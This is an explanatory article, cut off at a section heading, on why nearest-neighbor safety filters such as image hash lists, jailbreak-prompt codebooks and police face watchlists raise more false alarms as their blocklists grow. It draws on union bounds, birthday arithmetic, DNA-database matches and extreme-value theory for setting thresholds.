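# False positives in nearest-neighbor safety filters as blocklists grow

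## What is a nearest-neighbor safety filter, and what does its false positive rate measure?

A nearest-neighbor safety filter is a program that compares each incoming item, or query, with a stored list of forbidden items, called the blocklist, and blocks or flags the query if it is similar enough to any one of them. The query may be an uploaded photograph, a chatbot prompt, or a face that passes a camera. N is the number of entries in the blocklist. Because the filter looks for similarity rather than exact copies, it can catch a cropped version of a banned picture or a reworded version of a known attack, but it also sometimes catches harmless queries. Each new entry is one more thing that a harmless query might resemble, so a filter that rarely catches harmless queries with a thousand entries may catch them often with a million.

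### The decision rule

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built a plain example of such a filter. It guards a language model against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules, and its blocklist is a codebook of 13,811 of them. An embedding model first turns the query into an embedding: a vector of numbers, 1,024 of them here, computed so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The filter already holds a vector of the same kind for every entry. All the vectors have length one, so the inner product of any two is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The filter works out this number for the query x against every entry c and keeps only the largest:

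s(x) = max over all entries c of f(x) · c

Here f(x) is the embedding of the query. The filter blocks the query if s(x) is at or above a threshold τ and otherwise passes it to the language model.

Suppose the blocklist has three entries, the query's similarities to them are 0.31, 0.48 and 0.70, and τ is 0.66, the single threshold that Alanova and colleagues chose for all languages. Then s(x) is 0.70, so the filter blocks the query. The two lower scores don't affect the outcome.

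Filters that work on hashes follow the same rule with the sign reversed. They count the bits in which two codes differ, take the smallest count over the whole list, and declare a match when it is at or below the threshold. Face search mostly works this way too. According to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a 2022 note from the US standards agency, most algorithms compare the face with each of the N enrolled faces, sort the scores, and return the candidates that exceed a threshold. (A significant minority do something else, which matters later.)

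A nearest-neighbor safety filter differs from a k-nearest-neighbors classifier, which keeps labeled examples of every class, finds the k nearest to the query, and takes a majority vote. With k = 5, a harmless query whose nearest neighbors are one harmful example and four harmless ones is classified as harmless. A blocklist holds only forbidden items, so one close entry is enough to block the query. Adding an entry can raise s(x) or leave it unchanged but never lower it, so at a fixed threshold, every query that a list blocks stays blocked as the list grows.

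Developers choose the threshold by testing it on queries whose status they already know. Alanova and colleagues tried a range of values on held-out prompts and kept the one that caught the most attacks while blocking at most 1% of safe prompts. A benign query is one that should not match anything on the blocklist. The benign queries that a developer sets aside for choosing the threshold, and does not reuse for reporting results, form the calibration set.

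### Three kinds of blocklist, and the price of a wrong match

The oldest large blocklists hold hashes of illegal images. A perceptual hash is a short code for an image or video that stays nearly the same when somebody resizes, recompresses or lightly edits the file. A cryptographic hash changes entirely when even one pixel changes, so an altered picture counts as a new image and gets its own entry, according to *Our Methodology and Data Standards* from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline for child sexual abuse material. Growing lists are a problem for perceptual matching, because cryptographic matching has no threshold and its accidental matches are so improbable that the length of the list hardly matters.

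A false positive can seriously harm the person who uploaded the image. For intimate images shared without consent, *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, lists restricted access to the service and lost advertising or subscription income among the likely effects on the uploader. Ofcom wants more human review where a service has tuned its matching to miss as little as possible, because that setting produces more false positives. The consequences are more serious for child sexual abuse material. In a ministerial statement of 16 November, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026) announced amended codes under which services should ban users who share it; Parliament has 40 days to object. In the United States, companies that become aware of such material must report it to the National Center for Missing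 & Exploited Children, which referred more than 18.8 million reports to law enforcement in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Someone whose innocent picture matches a blocklist entry could therefore lose their account and face a police inquiry, unless a person reviews the picture first.

Lists of attack prompts are newer and shorter, and each false positive does less harm. A novelist who asks for a scene in which a prisoner talks a guard into ignoring orders may get a refusal, and will probably rephrase the request or go elsewhere. *SoK*, a survey of guardrails for language models (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), classes false positives as a loss of utility for legitimate users. But at the 1% ceiling on the false positive rate that Alanova and colleagues used, a service that handles a million ordinary prompts a day would refuse up to 10,000 of them.

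A face watchlist contains photographs of people the police are looking for, and the queries are the faces of everyone who walks past the camera. A wrong match can lead officers to stop the wrong person. SE Londoner reported that officers in London held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded fingerprint scans and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, an arrest in Florida was one of more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years.

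A filter can flag a harmless query because it resembles a forbidden item or because it resembles an entry that should never have been on the list. The second kind of error should be treated separately. To guard against it, NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before its hash goes on the shared list. StopNCII, a British service for adults whose intimate images others have shared or may share, cannot do this because the image never leaves the device of the person depicted, who makes the hash there. *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse*, by SWGfL, the charity that runs the service, describes this process.

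The distinction affects when a service should delete a hash under Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026). If a reviewer finds that a flagged picture is harmless, the service should delete the matching perceptual hash only when it reasonably believes that the two hashes are identical. A near match with a harmless picture shows only that the two hashes fell within the matching threshold, which is no evidence against the entry. The discussion below concerns accidental resemblance, the error that grows with N even when every entry is correct.

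### Four rates and one example

Suppose a blocklist has 1,000 entries and a tester runs 10,100 queries through the filter. Of these queries, 10,000 are benign, and the filter should catch the other 100.

The benign queries require 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million comparisons. Suppose 12 of them reach the threshold. The per-comparison false match rate, which NIST abbreviates as FMR, is then 12 in 10 million, or 0.00012%. This is the chance that a benign query matches one randomly chosen entry.

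Those 12 matches come from only 10 queries, because two of the queries each match two entries. The per-query false positive rate, the chance that a benign query matches at least one entry on the list, is therefore 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. NIST calls this the false positive identification rate (FPIR). It reflects how often users have benign uploads blocked, since an upload that matches two entries is still blocked only once. In this example it is about 800 times the per-comparison rate, so a buyer learns very little from a vendor's error rate unless the vendor says which of the two it is.

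Recall is the share of queries the filter should catch that it actually catches. If it catches 90 of 100 such queries, recall is 90%. Precision is the share of flagged queries that should have been flagged. If the filter flags 100 queries and 90 of those flags are correct, precision is also 90%.

Published sources use similar names for these different quantities. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, had a false alert rate of 0.0003% over more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, which is a per-query rate. SE Londoner, working from the force's deployment records, gave a false alert rate of 0.56% for 2025, down from 87.5% in 2020. Those must be shares of alerts, or one minus precision, because no force would run a system that falsely flagged 87.5% of passers-by. Under Ofcom's code, services should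 consider the proportion of detected content that is a false positive, which is also one minus precision. Wang and colleagues instead measure the share of benign queries that a guardrail flags or blocks.

### Why most flags can be wrong when true matches are rare

The filter in the example had 90% precision partly because about one in a hundred of the tester's queries was a true item. Ordinary traffic may contain far fewer. If only 1 query in 100,000 is a true item, then 10 million queries include 100 true items. With the same 90% recall and 0.1% per-query false positive rate, the filter catches 90 of them and also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 benign queries. Precision falls to 90 / (90 + 10,000), or about 0.9%.

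In general, if π is the share of queries that are true items, r is recall and f is the per-query false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When π is very small and false flags far outnumber true ones, precision is close to πr / f. Better recall hardly helps, since even a filter that caught all 100 true items would have a precision of only 1%. Precision depends almost entirely on f. For half the flags to be right, f would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one benign query in 111,000. If the list grew until f was ten times higher, at 1%, precision would drop to 0.09%, with 100,000 false flags for the same 90 true ones.

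Two police facial recognition operations recorded similar false positive rates but very different precision. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London railway stations and got one false alert and no correct ones. That is a false positive rate of about 0.0003% per face scanned, the same as the Metropolitan Police's, though a single event is too few to establish a rate. The Metropolitan Police's deployments over that year led to 962 arrests, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), against about ten false alerts, so nearly all its alerts were correct. The most likely reason the British Transport Police's precision was zero is that hardly anyone on the watchlist passed through the stations,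 although the results would look the same if the cameras had missed them.

### How long the lists are, and why they grow

As of 31 December 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. The IWF's list grew by 317,101 hashes in 2025, or about 11%, to 3,224,085, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. StopNCII is smaller but growing much faster. In November 2025 it was protecting 2 million images, 97% more than in 2024, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025).

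These totals cannot be used directly as N for a nearest-neighbor filter. A list of cryptographic hashes needs a separate entry for each slightly different copy of a picture, and a service that matches only exact copies does not face the threshold problem. Still, a service that ran perceptual matching against a list as long as NCMEC's would compare every upload with about 12 million entries.

Face watchlists are hundreds of times shorter. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records a watchlist of 16,843 entries, used in Ilford on 6 January 2026 with a minimum threshold of 0.64. Watchlist size varies from place to place. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists a watchlist of 9,233 entries for the city centre on 12 December 2025 and one of 2,734 for a shopping precinct the next day.

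Image lists grow partly because there is more material to add. INHOPE, the international network of hotlines, exchanged 4,781,125 records of suspected child sexual abuse material in 2025, an increase of over 450%, according to INHOPE's *Webinar recap launch of the 2025 annual report*. Generative AI adds to the supply. The IWF found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and NCMEC received more than 1.1 million reports from Amazon alone about possible abuse material in AI training data.

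The law also encourages larger blocklists. Ofcom's code on intimate images calls for a regularly updated set of hashes that covers a significant number of original items. Under the code, a service that finds an image missing from its databases should take reasonable steps to have it added. Ofcom (2026) told platforms to have hash matching for such images, or something equally effective, in place by 30 September. According to Mortimer in *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, the Crime and Policing Act now makes it mandatory to hash these images and share the hashes across the industry. The changes Murray announced in November would also introduce hash matching for terrorist material.

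Ofcom also expects services to remove hashes they have found to be wrong, but nothing in the totals above suggests that removals come close to keeping pace with additions. Ofcom asks services to review the balance between precision and recall at least every six months. A list that grows by 97% a year, as StopNCII's did, can get about 40% longer between reviews.

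## Why does a longer list produce more false alarms, and how fast do they grow?

Adding an entry never lowers a query's highest similarity to the list, so the per-query false positive rate at a fixed threshold cannot fall as the list grows. This is true for any embedding, hash or traffic, as long as nobody removes entries. How fast the rate rises is harder to determine and depends on how the comparisons are correlated.

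### The simplest formula

Let p be the per-comparison false match rate. A single entry fails to match a benign query with probability 1 − p. If the comparisons are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the others, the chance that all N entries fail to match is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one match is what remains:

per-query false positive rate = 1 − (1 − p)^N

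This is the binomial model, which NIST also uses for most face search algorithms. When Np is far below 1, the formula is almost exactly Np, because hardly any query matches two entries and the separate chances add up. A list that is 40% longer then produces 40% more false positives.

With p at one in a million, the rates are:

| Entries (N) | Approximation (Np) | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
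| 10,000 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 63% |

Queries in the last row match one entry on average, but about 37% match nothing and 26% match two or more.

The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is about one in a million. That result would be reason to suspect the coins if it came on the first try, but not if it came after a million tries. *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996), a report by the US National Research Council, uses this comparison to explain why a DNA match found by searching a database needs its own statistics.

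A longer list can produce more false alarms even if the individual comparisons get no worse. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (Friedman, 2019) found that the error curves for one-to-one comparisons did not change systematically as the gallery (the stored set) grew. Over the same range, the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell linearly with the logarithm of gallery size. That share is a different measure from the false positive rate, but the cause is similar: more entries mean more chances for a stranger to score well.

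The best accidental match also gets closer as the list grows, which can make it harder for a person to reject. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with police-style photo lineups. The researchers searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 mugshots for the face most similar to a "culprit" who was not in the results, and put that innocent man's picture in a lineup with five others. With larger galleries, participants were more likely to make an incorrect identification and were more confident in it. They worked from memory, so a content reviewer who can compare the two pictures side by side should do better, but a service that holds only the hash of the forbidden picture cannot show it to the reviewer.

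### What holds without independence

Independence is a doubtful assumption for a filter, since the same query takes part in all N comparisons. The union bound does without it. For any set of events, the chance that at least one happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. If every entry has the same match probability p, then

per-query false positive rate ≤ Np

The sum can overstate the number of affected queries but never understate it, because it counts a query once for every entry it matches. In the earlier example with 1,000 entries, 12 matches came from 10 of the 10,000 benign queries, so the sum was 0.12% and the true rate was 0.10%. The bound still holds when some entries are more prone to accidental matches than others, as the National Academies' report points out, but the sum then has to use each entry's individual probability.

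The rate also can't be lower than the match probability of the most match-prone entry. If a million entries each match one benign query in a million, the per-query rate could be anywhere from 0.0001%, when all the entries are copies of one item, to 100%, when every query matches exactly one entry. The 63% in the table assumes that entries match independently.

The same inequality underlies the Bonferroni correction in statistics. To keep the chance of any false positive across N hypothesis tests below α, a statistician runs each test at the stricter level α/N. Each comparison in a filter tests the hypothesis that the query is unrelated to that entry. To guarantee a per-query false-positive rate of at most 0.1% with a million entries, a developer needs a per-comparison rate of one in a billion. The guarantee holds whether or not the comparisons are independent. If their false positives overlap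 heavily, though, the threshold is stricter than necessary, and the filter misses forbidden items that it could have caught while still meeting the 0.1% target.

Researchers who run thousands of tests often choose a looser target, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of positive results that are false. For one benign query, the choice makes no difference because any match is false, so a single match makes the share 100%. Over a stream of queries, the two targets differ. The false discovery rate is then roughly one minus precision, so a filter that raises more correct flags can also raise more wrong ones and still meet the target.

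Suppose a service handles 10 million queries, 100,000 of them true items, and wants at most 10% of its flags to be wrong. At 90% recall, it makes 90,000 correct flags and can make up to 10,000 wrong ones, a per-query false positive rate of about 0.1%. With only 100 true items, as in the earlier precision example, it can make only 10 wrong flags, and the permitted rate drops to 0.0001%. A longer list can also raise the number of correct flags along with the wrong ones, so precision may hold steady while more harmless uploads get blocked. A team that reviews flags can reasonably plan by the false discovery rate, but the per-query rate matters more to someone uploading a harmless picture because it is the chance that the picture gets blocked.

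### Why growth is often slower

The value of p is an average, and benign queries differ widely in how easily they match. Let p(x) be the chance that a particular benign query x matches a randomly drawn entry. This chance may be practically zero for a photograph of a brick wall, and a thousand times the average for a harmless picture in the same style and setting as much of the forbidden material.

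If the entries are independent draws from one source, the binomial formula is exact for each query taken separately. The rate for the whole traffic is the average of the results:

per-query false positive rate = average over x of [1 − (1 − p(x))^N]

This can be far lower than the simple formula gives when you use the average p. For example, if 1% of benign queries have p(x) = 0.01 and the other 99% can never match anything, the average p is 0.0001.

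| Entries (N) | Simple formula with average p | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.096% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

At 1,000 entries the average number of matches per query is 0.1, which equals Np. But all of those matches fall on the susceptible 1% of queries, which average about ten each. The filter can block a query only once, so after those queries are blocked, a longer list adds no new false alarms. The simple formula is always either exact or too high here. This is because 1 − (1 − p)^N rises more slowly as p increases, so variation in p around its average lowers the overall false-alarm rate.

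False alarms also affect some users much more than others, which an overall rate doesn't show. In the example, the filter blocks the same queries every time, so a person whose ordinary work produces them would almost always be blocked, while everyone else would never notice the filter.

An added entry mainly raises the false positive rate for queries that resemble it, an effect well known in face search. Argueta and colleagues note that doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate but hardly affects searches for women. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) concludes that watchlists have a higher false positive rate for people from groups that are heavily represented on them.

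Near-duplicate entries also slow the growth in false alarms. If a hotline adds ten slightly altered copies of one picture, a perceptual filter compares each upload with ten codes that are nearly the same. A benign upload that doesn't match the first code probably won't match the other nine, so the ten entries add little more risk of a false alarm than one would.

### Measuring the rate of growth

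The growth exponent puts a number on this. Write f for the per-query false positive rate. The exponent is the power β in

−ln(1 − f) ∝ N^β

The logarithm corrects for the fact that f cannot exceed 100%, which would make growth seem to slow on a long list even if the comparisons were independent. Under the binomial formula, −ln(1 − f) equals −N ln(1 − p), which is proportional to N, so β is 1 at every length. When f is small, −ln(1 − f) is nearly equal to f, so making the list ten times as long multiplies the false positive rate by about 10^β. That is a factor of 10 if β is 1, about 3 if β is 0.5, and 1 (no change) if β is 0.

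Two measurements are enough to estimate β. If f is 0.1% with 1,000 entries and 0.5% with 10,000, then −ln(1 − f) grows 5.01-fold while the list grows tenfold, so β is log 5.01 / log 10, or 0.70. If that exponent held, the false-positive rate at 100,000 entries would be about 2.5%. The simple formula, starting from the first measurement, gives 9.5%.

The exponent may change as the list grows. In the example with the susceptible 1%, β is 0.82 between 10 and 100 entries, 0.20 between 100 and 1,000, and practically zero after that. A developer who measured only the growth from 10 to 100 entries and extrapolated to 10,000 would expect a false positive rate of about 25%, when the true rate is 1%.

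With N entries, the filter already blocks nearly all queries whose p(x) is well above 1/N, and nearly all of those well below 1/N still pass, so growth comes from queries with p(x) near 1/N. A steady exponent β below 1 therefore requires a steady supply of less and less susceptible queries, with the share of queries whose p(x) is above a level t proportional to t^−β over the relevant range. For β = 0.5, lowering t a hundredfold must make that share ten times larger. Real traffic may come close to this over some range of list lengths, but there is no general reason to expect it over all of them.

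β cannot exceed 1 as long as the entries are independent draws from one source and the traffic stays the same, but it can if the source changes. Suppose a list of attack prompts starts with 1,000 long, strange texts that each match one benign prompt in a million. The curators then add 9,000 short ones that read more like ordinary requests and each match one in 100,000. Assuming independence, the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 8.7%, whereas a forecast from the first 1,000 entries would have been 1.0%. Over that step, β is 1.96. The union bound still holds for the sum of the actual match probabilities, but N times the old p is no longer an upper bound.

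### One query against a list, or every pair

So far each query has met the list once. Deduplication is a different task: it looks for repeated items within a collection, and so compares every item with every other. N items make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and the expected number of false pairs is

p × N(N − 1)/2

which grows with the square of N. With p at one in a billion and a million items, there are about 500 billion pairs and about 500 of them match by accident. At the same p, one benign query against a list of a million has a 0.1% chance of a false match.

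In the birthday problem, 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not, because they form 253 pairs. Daugman (2023) worked out the biometric equivalent in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*. If each pair among N people has an independent probability p of a false match, the chance of no false match is (1 − p)^(N(N−1)/2), which drops below one half when N passes roughly √(1.386/p). For a face recognition system that wrongly matches one pair in 1,000, this takes 38 people. At one in a million it takes 1,177, and at one in a billion it takes 37,229. By contrast, a single query at one in a billion would need a list of about 693 million entries before a false match became more likely than not.

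Pairs that share a member may not be independent. In *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security*, Durbet, Grollemund and colleagues (2024) redid the calculation without assuming independence and confirmed Daugman's approximation. The expected number of false pairs is the same either way, because expected counts add whether or not the pairs are independent.

India's national identity program shows how searching a growing list turns into comparing every pair on it. To stop people from enrolling twice and collecting double subsidies, the program compared each new applicant with everyone already enrolled. Each enrollment was one query against the list, but across 1.4 billion people the searches added up to all the pairs. Daugman argues that face recognition would have produced an overwhelming number of false matches from the start, and that iris patterns are random enough to avoid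 this.

A blocklist of 10,000 entries contains about 50 million pairs that a developer could use to estimate p, but duplicate entries would inflate the estimate. Daugman also warns that if just one person is in a dataset of N people under two names, the measured false match rate cannot fall below about 2/N², however strict the threshold. For 10,000 entries, that is one in 50 million. NIST avoided the problem in its iris tests by comparing two groups of people who lived far apart, which gave it 1.2 trillion comparisons with no plausible overlap.

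### Matches in DNA databases

Both kinds of calculation have been applied to forensic DNA databases, partly in court. A DNA profile consists of two numbers for each of a fixed set of places on the chromosomes, called loci. The United States used 13 loci until 2017. In 2001 Kathryn Troyer, an analyst at Arizona's state crime laboratory, found two felons whose profiles matched at nine of the 13. One was black and the other white, and the FBI put the odds of such a match between unrelated people as low as 1 in 113 billion, according to an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. A defense lawyer, Bicka Barlow, later subpoenaed a search of the whole database, the Los Angeles Times (2008) reported. The search of 65,493 profiles found 122 pairs that matched at nine loci, 20 at ten, one at 11 and one at 12.

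Those profiles form more than two billion pairs. Weir (2007), in *The rarity of DNA profiles*, used an estimate of 1 in 754 million for the profile in the first reported match to calculate a 94% chance that some pair in the database would match that closely. Brenner (2007), in *Arizona DNA Database Matches*, also counted the 715 ways to choose nine loci from 13, each of which gives a pair another chance to match. Assuming unrelated people and independent loci, Brenner expected 68 pairs to match at nine loci.

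Brenner also criticized the mathematician Keith Devlin, who had found it alarming that about 1 profile in 228 matched another at nine or more loci. That figure is a per-query rate, and it describes the same data as the much smaller per-comparison rate. The 144 matching pairs amount to one in about 15 million comparisons, so a profile compared with 65,492 others has a 0.44% chance of a match, or 1 in 228.

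Birthday arithmetic accounts for most of the nine-locus pairs but a much smaller share of the ten-locus pairs, of which Brenner expected only 2.2. An excess that increases with the closeness of the match suggests that the database includes relatives. Mueller (2008), in *Can simple population genetic models reconcile partial match frequencies*, simulated databases with Arizona's mix of ethnic groups. Without relatives or subgroups of shared ancestry, the simulations averaged 100 nine-locus pairs and 3.9 ten-locus pairs. Adding siblings or subgroups alone could not reproduce both observed counts, but adding both could if the database contained between 1,000 and 3,000 pairs of siblings. Nobody had checked whether it did, and Mueller left the question open. The statistician James Curran, quoted in University of Washington lecture notes, was more confident, arguing that theory predicts such matches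 and that they strengthen the models.

For a blocklist, the equivalent of siblings is benign material that shares an origin with an entry, such as another frame from the same film or another prompt written from the same template. If such material is common in the traffic, a value of p calculated by assuming that items are unrelated will be too low.

Police who search a database with DNA from a crime scene are running one query against a list. The National Academies' report recommends multiplying the random-match probability by N, the number of profiles in the database, which is an application of the union bound. If a profile occurs in one person in a million and the database holds 1,000 people, the chance of an accidental match is at most 1 in 1,000. In the California case that led Barlow to Arizona, the prosecutor gave the odds of a coincidence as 1 in 108 trillion. Multiplying by the 360,000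 profiles that the state then held gives about 1 in 300 million.

*Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) reaches much the same result using the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a match favors one explanation over another. A lone match from a database search is weaker evidence than a match with an existing suspect, by a factor equal to the number of profiles. *Forensic identification* (2012) shows, however, that if the database expands and the match remains the only one, the person is more likely to be the culprit, because each new profile that fails to match eliminates another candidate. This objection concerns how far to believe a match that has already occurred, and it assumes there is a culprit to find. Multiplying by N instead gives how often a search would produce a match if the culprit were not in the database. That is the better guide to a safety filter's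 false alarms, because most of its queries correspond to nothing on any list.

On 1 January 2017, the American standard for DNA profiles went from 13 loci to 20, partly because the national database had grown to nearly 16 million profiles. Larger databases need more loci to keep accidental matches rare, as a 2015 NIST poster explained. In *NIST Research Enables Enhanced DNA "Fingerprints"* (2016), NIST compared the change to adding an area code in a growing city.

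The extra loci mattered most for damaged samples. If seven loci are unreadable, a 13-locus profile has only six left. At Brenner's average of one chance match in 13.66 per locus, searching 16 million unrelated people would then produce two or three accidental matches. A 20-locus profile would still have 13 readable loci, and only about one search in 36 million would produce an accidental match. The database received its 20 millionth profile in April 2021, according to HSToday's *The FBI's Combined DNA Index System (CODIS) Hits Major Milestone*. Growth from 16 to 20 million profiles increases the number of pairs by 56%, whereas seven extra loci of average variability make an accidental match between any two complete profiles almost 90 million times less likely.

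## How far must the threshold move to hold the false positive rate steady?

The extra DNA loci made accidental matches rarer by adding information to each profile. The operator of a safety filter usually can't add information to an embedding, but can raise the threshold. By the Bonferroni correction, if the blocklist has N entries, a false positive rate of f/N per comparison is enough to keep the rate per query at most f.

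How far the threshold must rise to hold the false positive rate steady depends on how quickly benign scores become rarer near the top of their range. If each small increase in the threshold cuts false matches tenfold, three increases offset a thousandfold longer blocklist. If benign scores become rarer only slowly, the threshold may have to rise above the scores of most true matches.

### The largest of N scores

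Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest of many values, such as the highest flood in a century. A filter's score s(x) is such a value because it is the largest of N similarities.

In iris recognition, for example, the tilt of a person's head is unknown, so the software compares two iris codes at several rotations and keeps the smallest distance, meaning the smallest share of bits that disagree. *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (Daugman, 2005) reports that the average distance between different eyes fell from 0.499 at one rotation to 0.456 when the smallest of seven was kept, even though the eyes were no more alike. The smallest of seven independent draws from a normal distribution with the single-rotation mean and spread would average 0.453.

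The central result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. It does for the maximum what the central limit theorem does for the average. Take the largest of N independent values from one distribution, and shift and rescale it as N grows. If its distribution settles into a limit that isn't a single point, that limit must have one of three shapes. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, give a single formula for all of them:

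G(x) = exp(−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ))

The shape parameter γ describes the upper tail of the original scores:

- If γ is zero, the limit is the Gumbel distribution, and the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)). Normal and exponential scores lead here.
- If γ is positive, the limit is the Fréchet distribution. It arises from heavy tails, which fall only as a power of the score, as in the Cauchy distribution.
- If γ is negative, the limit is the Weibull distribution. It arises when scores have a hard upper limit and thin out as a power of the remaining gap, as uniform scores do.

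Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, which rules out the Fréchet limit for embedding filters. But filters operate well below 1, and over a limited range the tail of a bounded score can look exponential or even heavy.

### The threshold under each kind of tail

Suppose benign similarities follow a normal distribution, and measure the threshold in standard deviations above their mean. For a 0.1% target it must be 3.09 with one entry, 4.75 with 1,000 and 6.00 with a million. The normal tail falls roughly as e^(−τ²/2), where τ is the threshold, so setting it equal to f/N gives

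τ ≈ √(2 ln(N/f))

This approximation overestimates the threshold (6.44 instead of 6.00 at a million entries), but it shows why each tenfold increase in entries requires a smaller move. The threshold must move 0.63 standard deviations when the blocklist grows from one entry to ten, but only 0.39 when it grows from 100,000 to a million.

With an exponential tail the steps stay the same size. If the chance of exceeding τ is Ce^(−λτ), setting it equal to f/N gives

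τ = (ln N + ln(C/f)) / λ

If the chance that a given entry causes a false positive falls as e^(−λτ), each tenfold growth in the blocklist adds ln 10 / λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the threshold τ, however long the list already is. A heavy tail requires much larger increases. If the chance falls as τ^(−a), each tenfold growth multiplies the threshold by 10^(1/a), which is 2.15 for a = 3. With a similarity score that cannot exceed 1, the threshold would soon reach that limit.

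Filters that use distances need a different calculation, which depends on the intrinsic dimension d of the data. This is the number of independent directions in which items actually vary, and it is usually far smaller than the number of coordinates in the vector. Within a small distance r of an entry, the share of benign items is proportional to r^d, just as the volume of a ball is. Setting that share equal to f/N gives

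r ∝ N^(−1/d)

If the list grows a thousandfold, the radius halves when d is 10 and shrinks by about 7% when d is 100. This is the Weibull case with γ = −1/d, so the tail is hard to distinguish from an exponential one when d is large.

The same rule can be applied to cosine similarity, because the squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine. Take the threshold of 0.66 from the jailbreak filter described earlier. If the power law held over the whole range, a thousandfold longer list would need a threshold of 0.915 at d = 10 but only 0.704 at d = 100. Raising the threshold loses the true matches that lie between the old radius and the new one. The smaller move doesn't necessarily lose fewer of them, because in high dimensions benign distances crowd into a narrow band, and true matches may crowd there too.

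All these rules treat the N comparisons as if their false positives never overlap. If the growth exponent β is below 1, making the list ten times longer multiplies the per-query rate at the old threshold by only 10^β, so a smaller threshold change is enough to offset the increase. For example, if β is 0.5 and the per-query rate falls exponentially as the threshold rises, the threshold needs to move only half as far as it would if β were 1. This works only if β stays the same at the stricter threshold, which a developer would have to check.

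### Fitting the tail of real scores

Nobody knows in advance which tail the scores of a particular embedding model have. The usual approach is to choose a cutoff u near the top of the benign scores, discard everything below it, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the rest. A companion theorem to Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko shows that scores above a high enough cutoff approximately follow this distribution for most well-known starting distributions. It has the same shape parameter γ and a scale σ. If q is the share of benign comparisons above the cutoff, the quantile formula in Engelke and colleagues gives the threshold for a list of any length:

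τ = u + (σ/γ) × [(qN/f)^γ − 1]

When γ is zero, this becomes u + σ ln(qN/f), the exponential rule.

The formula is easy to use, but it is also easy to trust too much, because small changes in γ move the threshold a lot. Suppose 0.1% of benign similarities exceed 0.50, σ is 0.03, and the developer wants a 0.1% false positive rate with a million entries. The formula gives a threshold of 0.72 if γ is −0.1, 0.91 if γ is 0, and 1.39 if γ is 0.1. The last threshold is unusable because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1.

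Those three values of γ are hard to tell apart. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give a large-sample variance from which the standard error of γ is about (1 + γ)/√k, where k is the number of scores above the cutoff. With 100 such scores the standard error is about 0.1. With 10,000 it is 0.01, and a one-standard-error range for the threshold narrows to between 0.89 and 0.94. (These ranges hold σ fixed, which overstates the spread somewhat, because the fitted σ tends to move the other way.)

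Ten thousand scores above the cutoff hold less information than 10,000 independent scores would, because high scores come in clusters. A susceptible query produces many at once, and so does a group of near-duplicate entries. The requirement is therefore less modest than it sounds, even though 10,000 queries against 1,000 entries make 10 million comparisons. Early work on floods and storms handled the same problem by keeping only the peak of each cluster, and a filter developer can similarly keep only each query's highest score.

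The choice of cutoff also matters, because a high cutoff leaves few scores to fit and a low one includes ordinary scores that don't follow the tail. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 methods for choosing it and warn against simply taking a fixed percentage of the data. In their main example, summer rainfall in Padova from 1878 to 2016, the fitted shape varied with the cutoff, but the maximum likelihood estimate of the 100-year rainfall stayed nearly constant. That is encouraging, but estimating a 100-year level from 139 years of records takes little extrapolation, while planning for a list a thousand times longer means estimating a score that is a thousand times rarer.

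Even unlimited data above the cutoff would not remove the error. Normal scores belong to the γ = 0 family, but their tail approaches the exponential limit so slowly that in practice the fitted γ is negative. Suppose a developer has a perfect record of normal scores above 3.09 standard deviations and wants the threshold for a million entries. The correct threshold is 6.00, but an exponential fit to those scores gives 6.92. A generalized Pareto fit with the right mean and variance gives 5.77, which wrongly flags about 0.4% of benign queries, four times the target.

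Engelke and colleagues point out that there is no information where there are no data, so any guarantee beyond the range of the data needs an extra assumption. Extrapolation is for planning, before the entries exist. A developer who already has the million entries can test a threshold without that assumption by running 10,000 benign queries against the whole list, which would produce about ten false positives at the right threshold.

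### What a stricter threshold costs in recall

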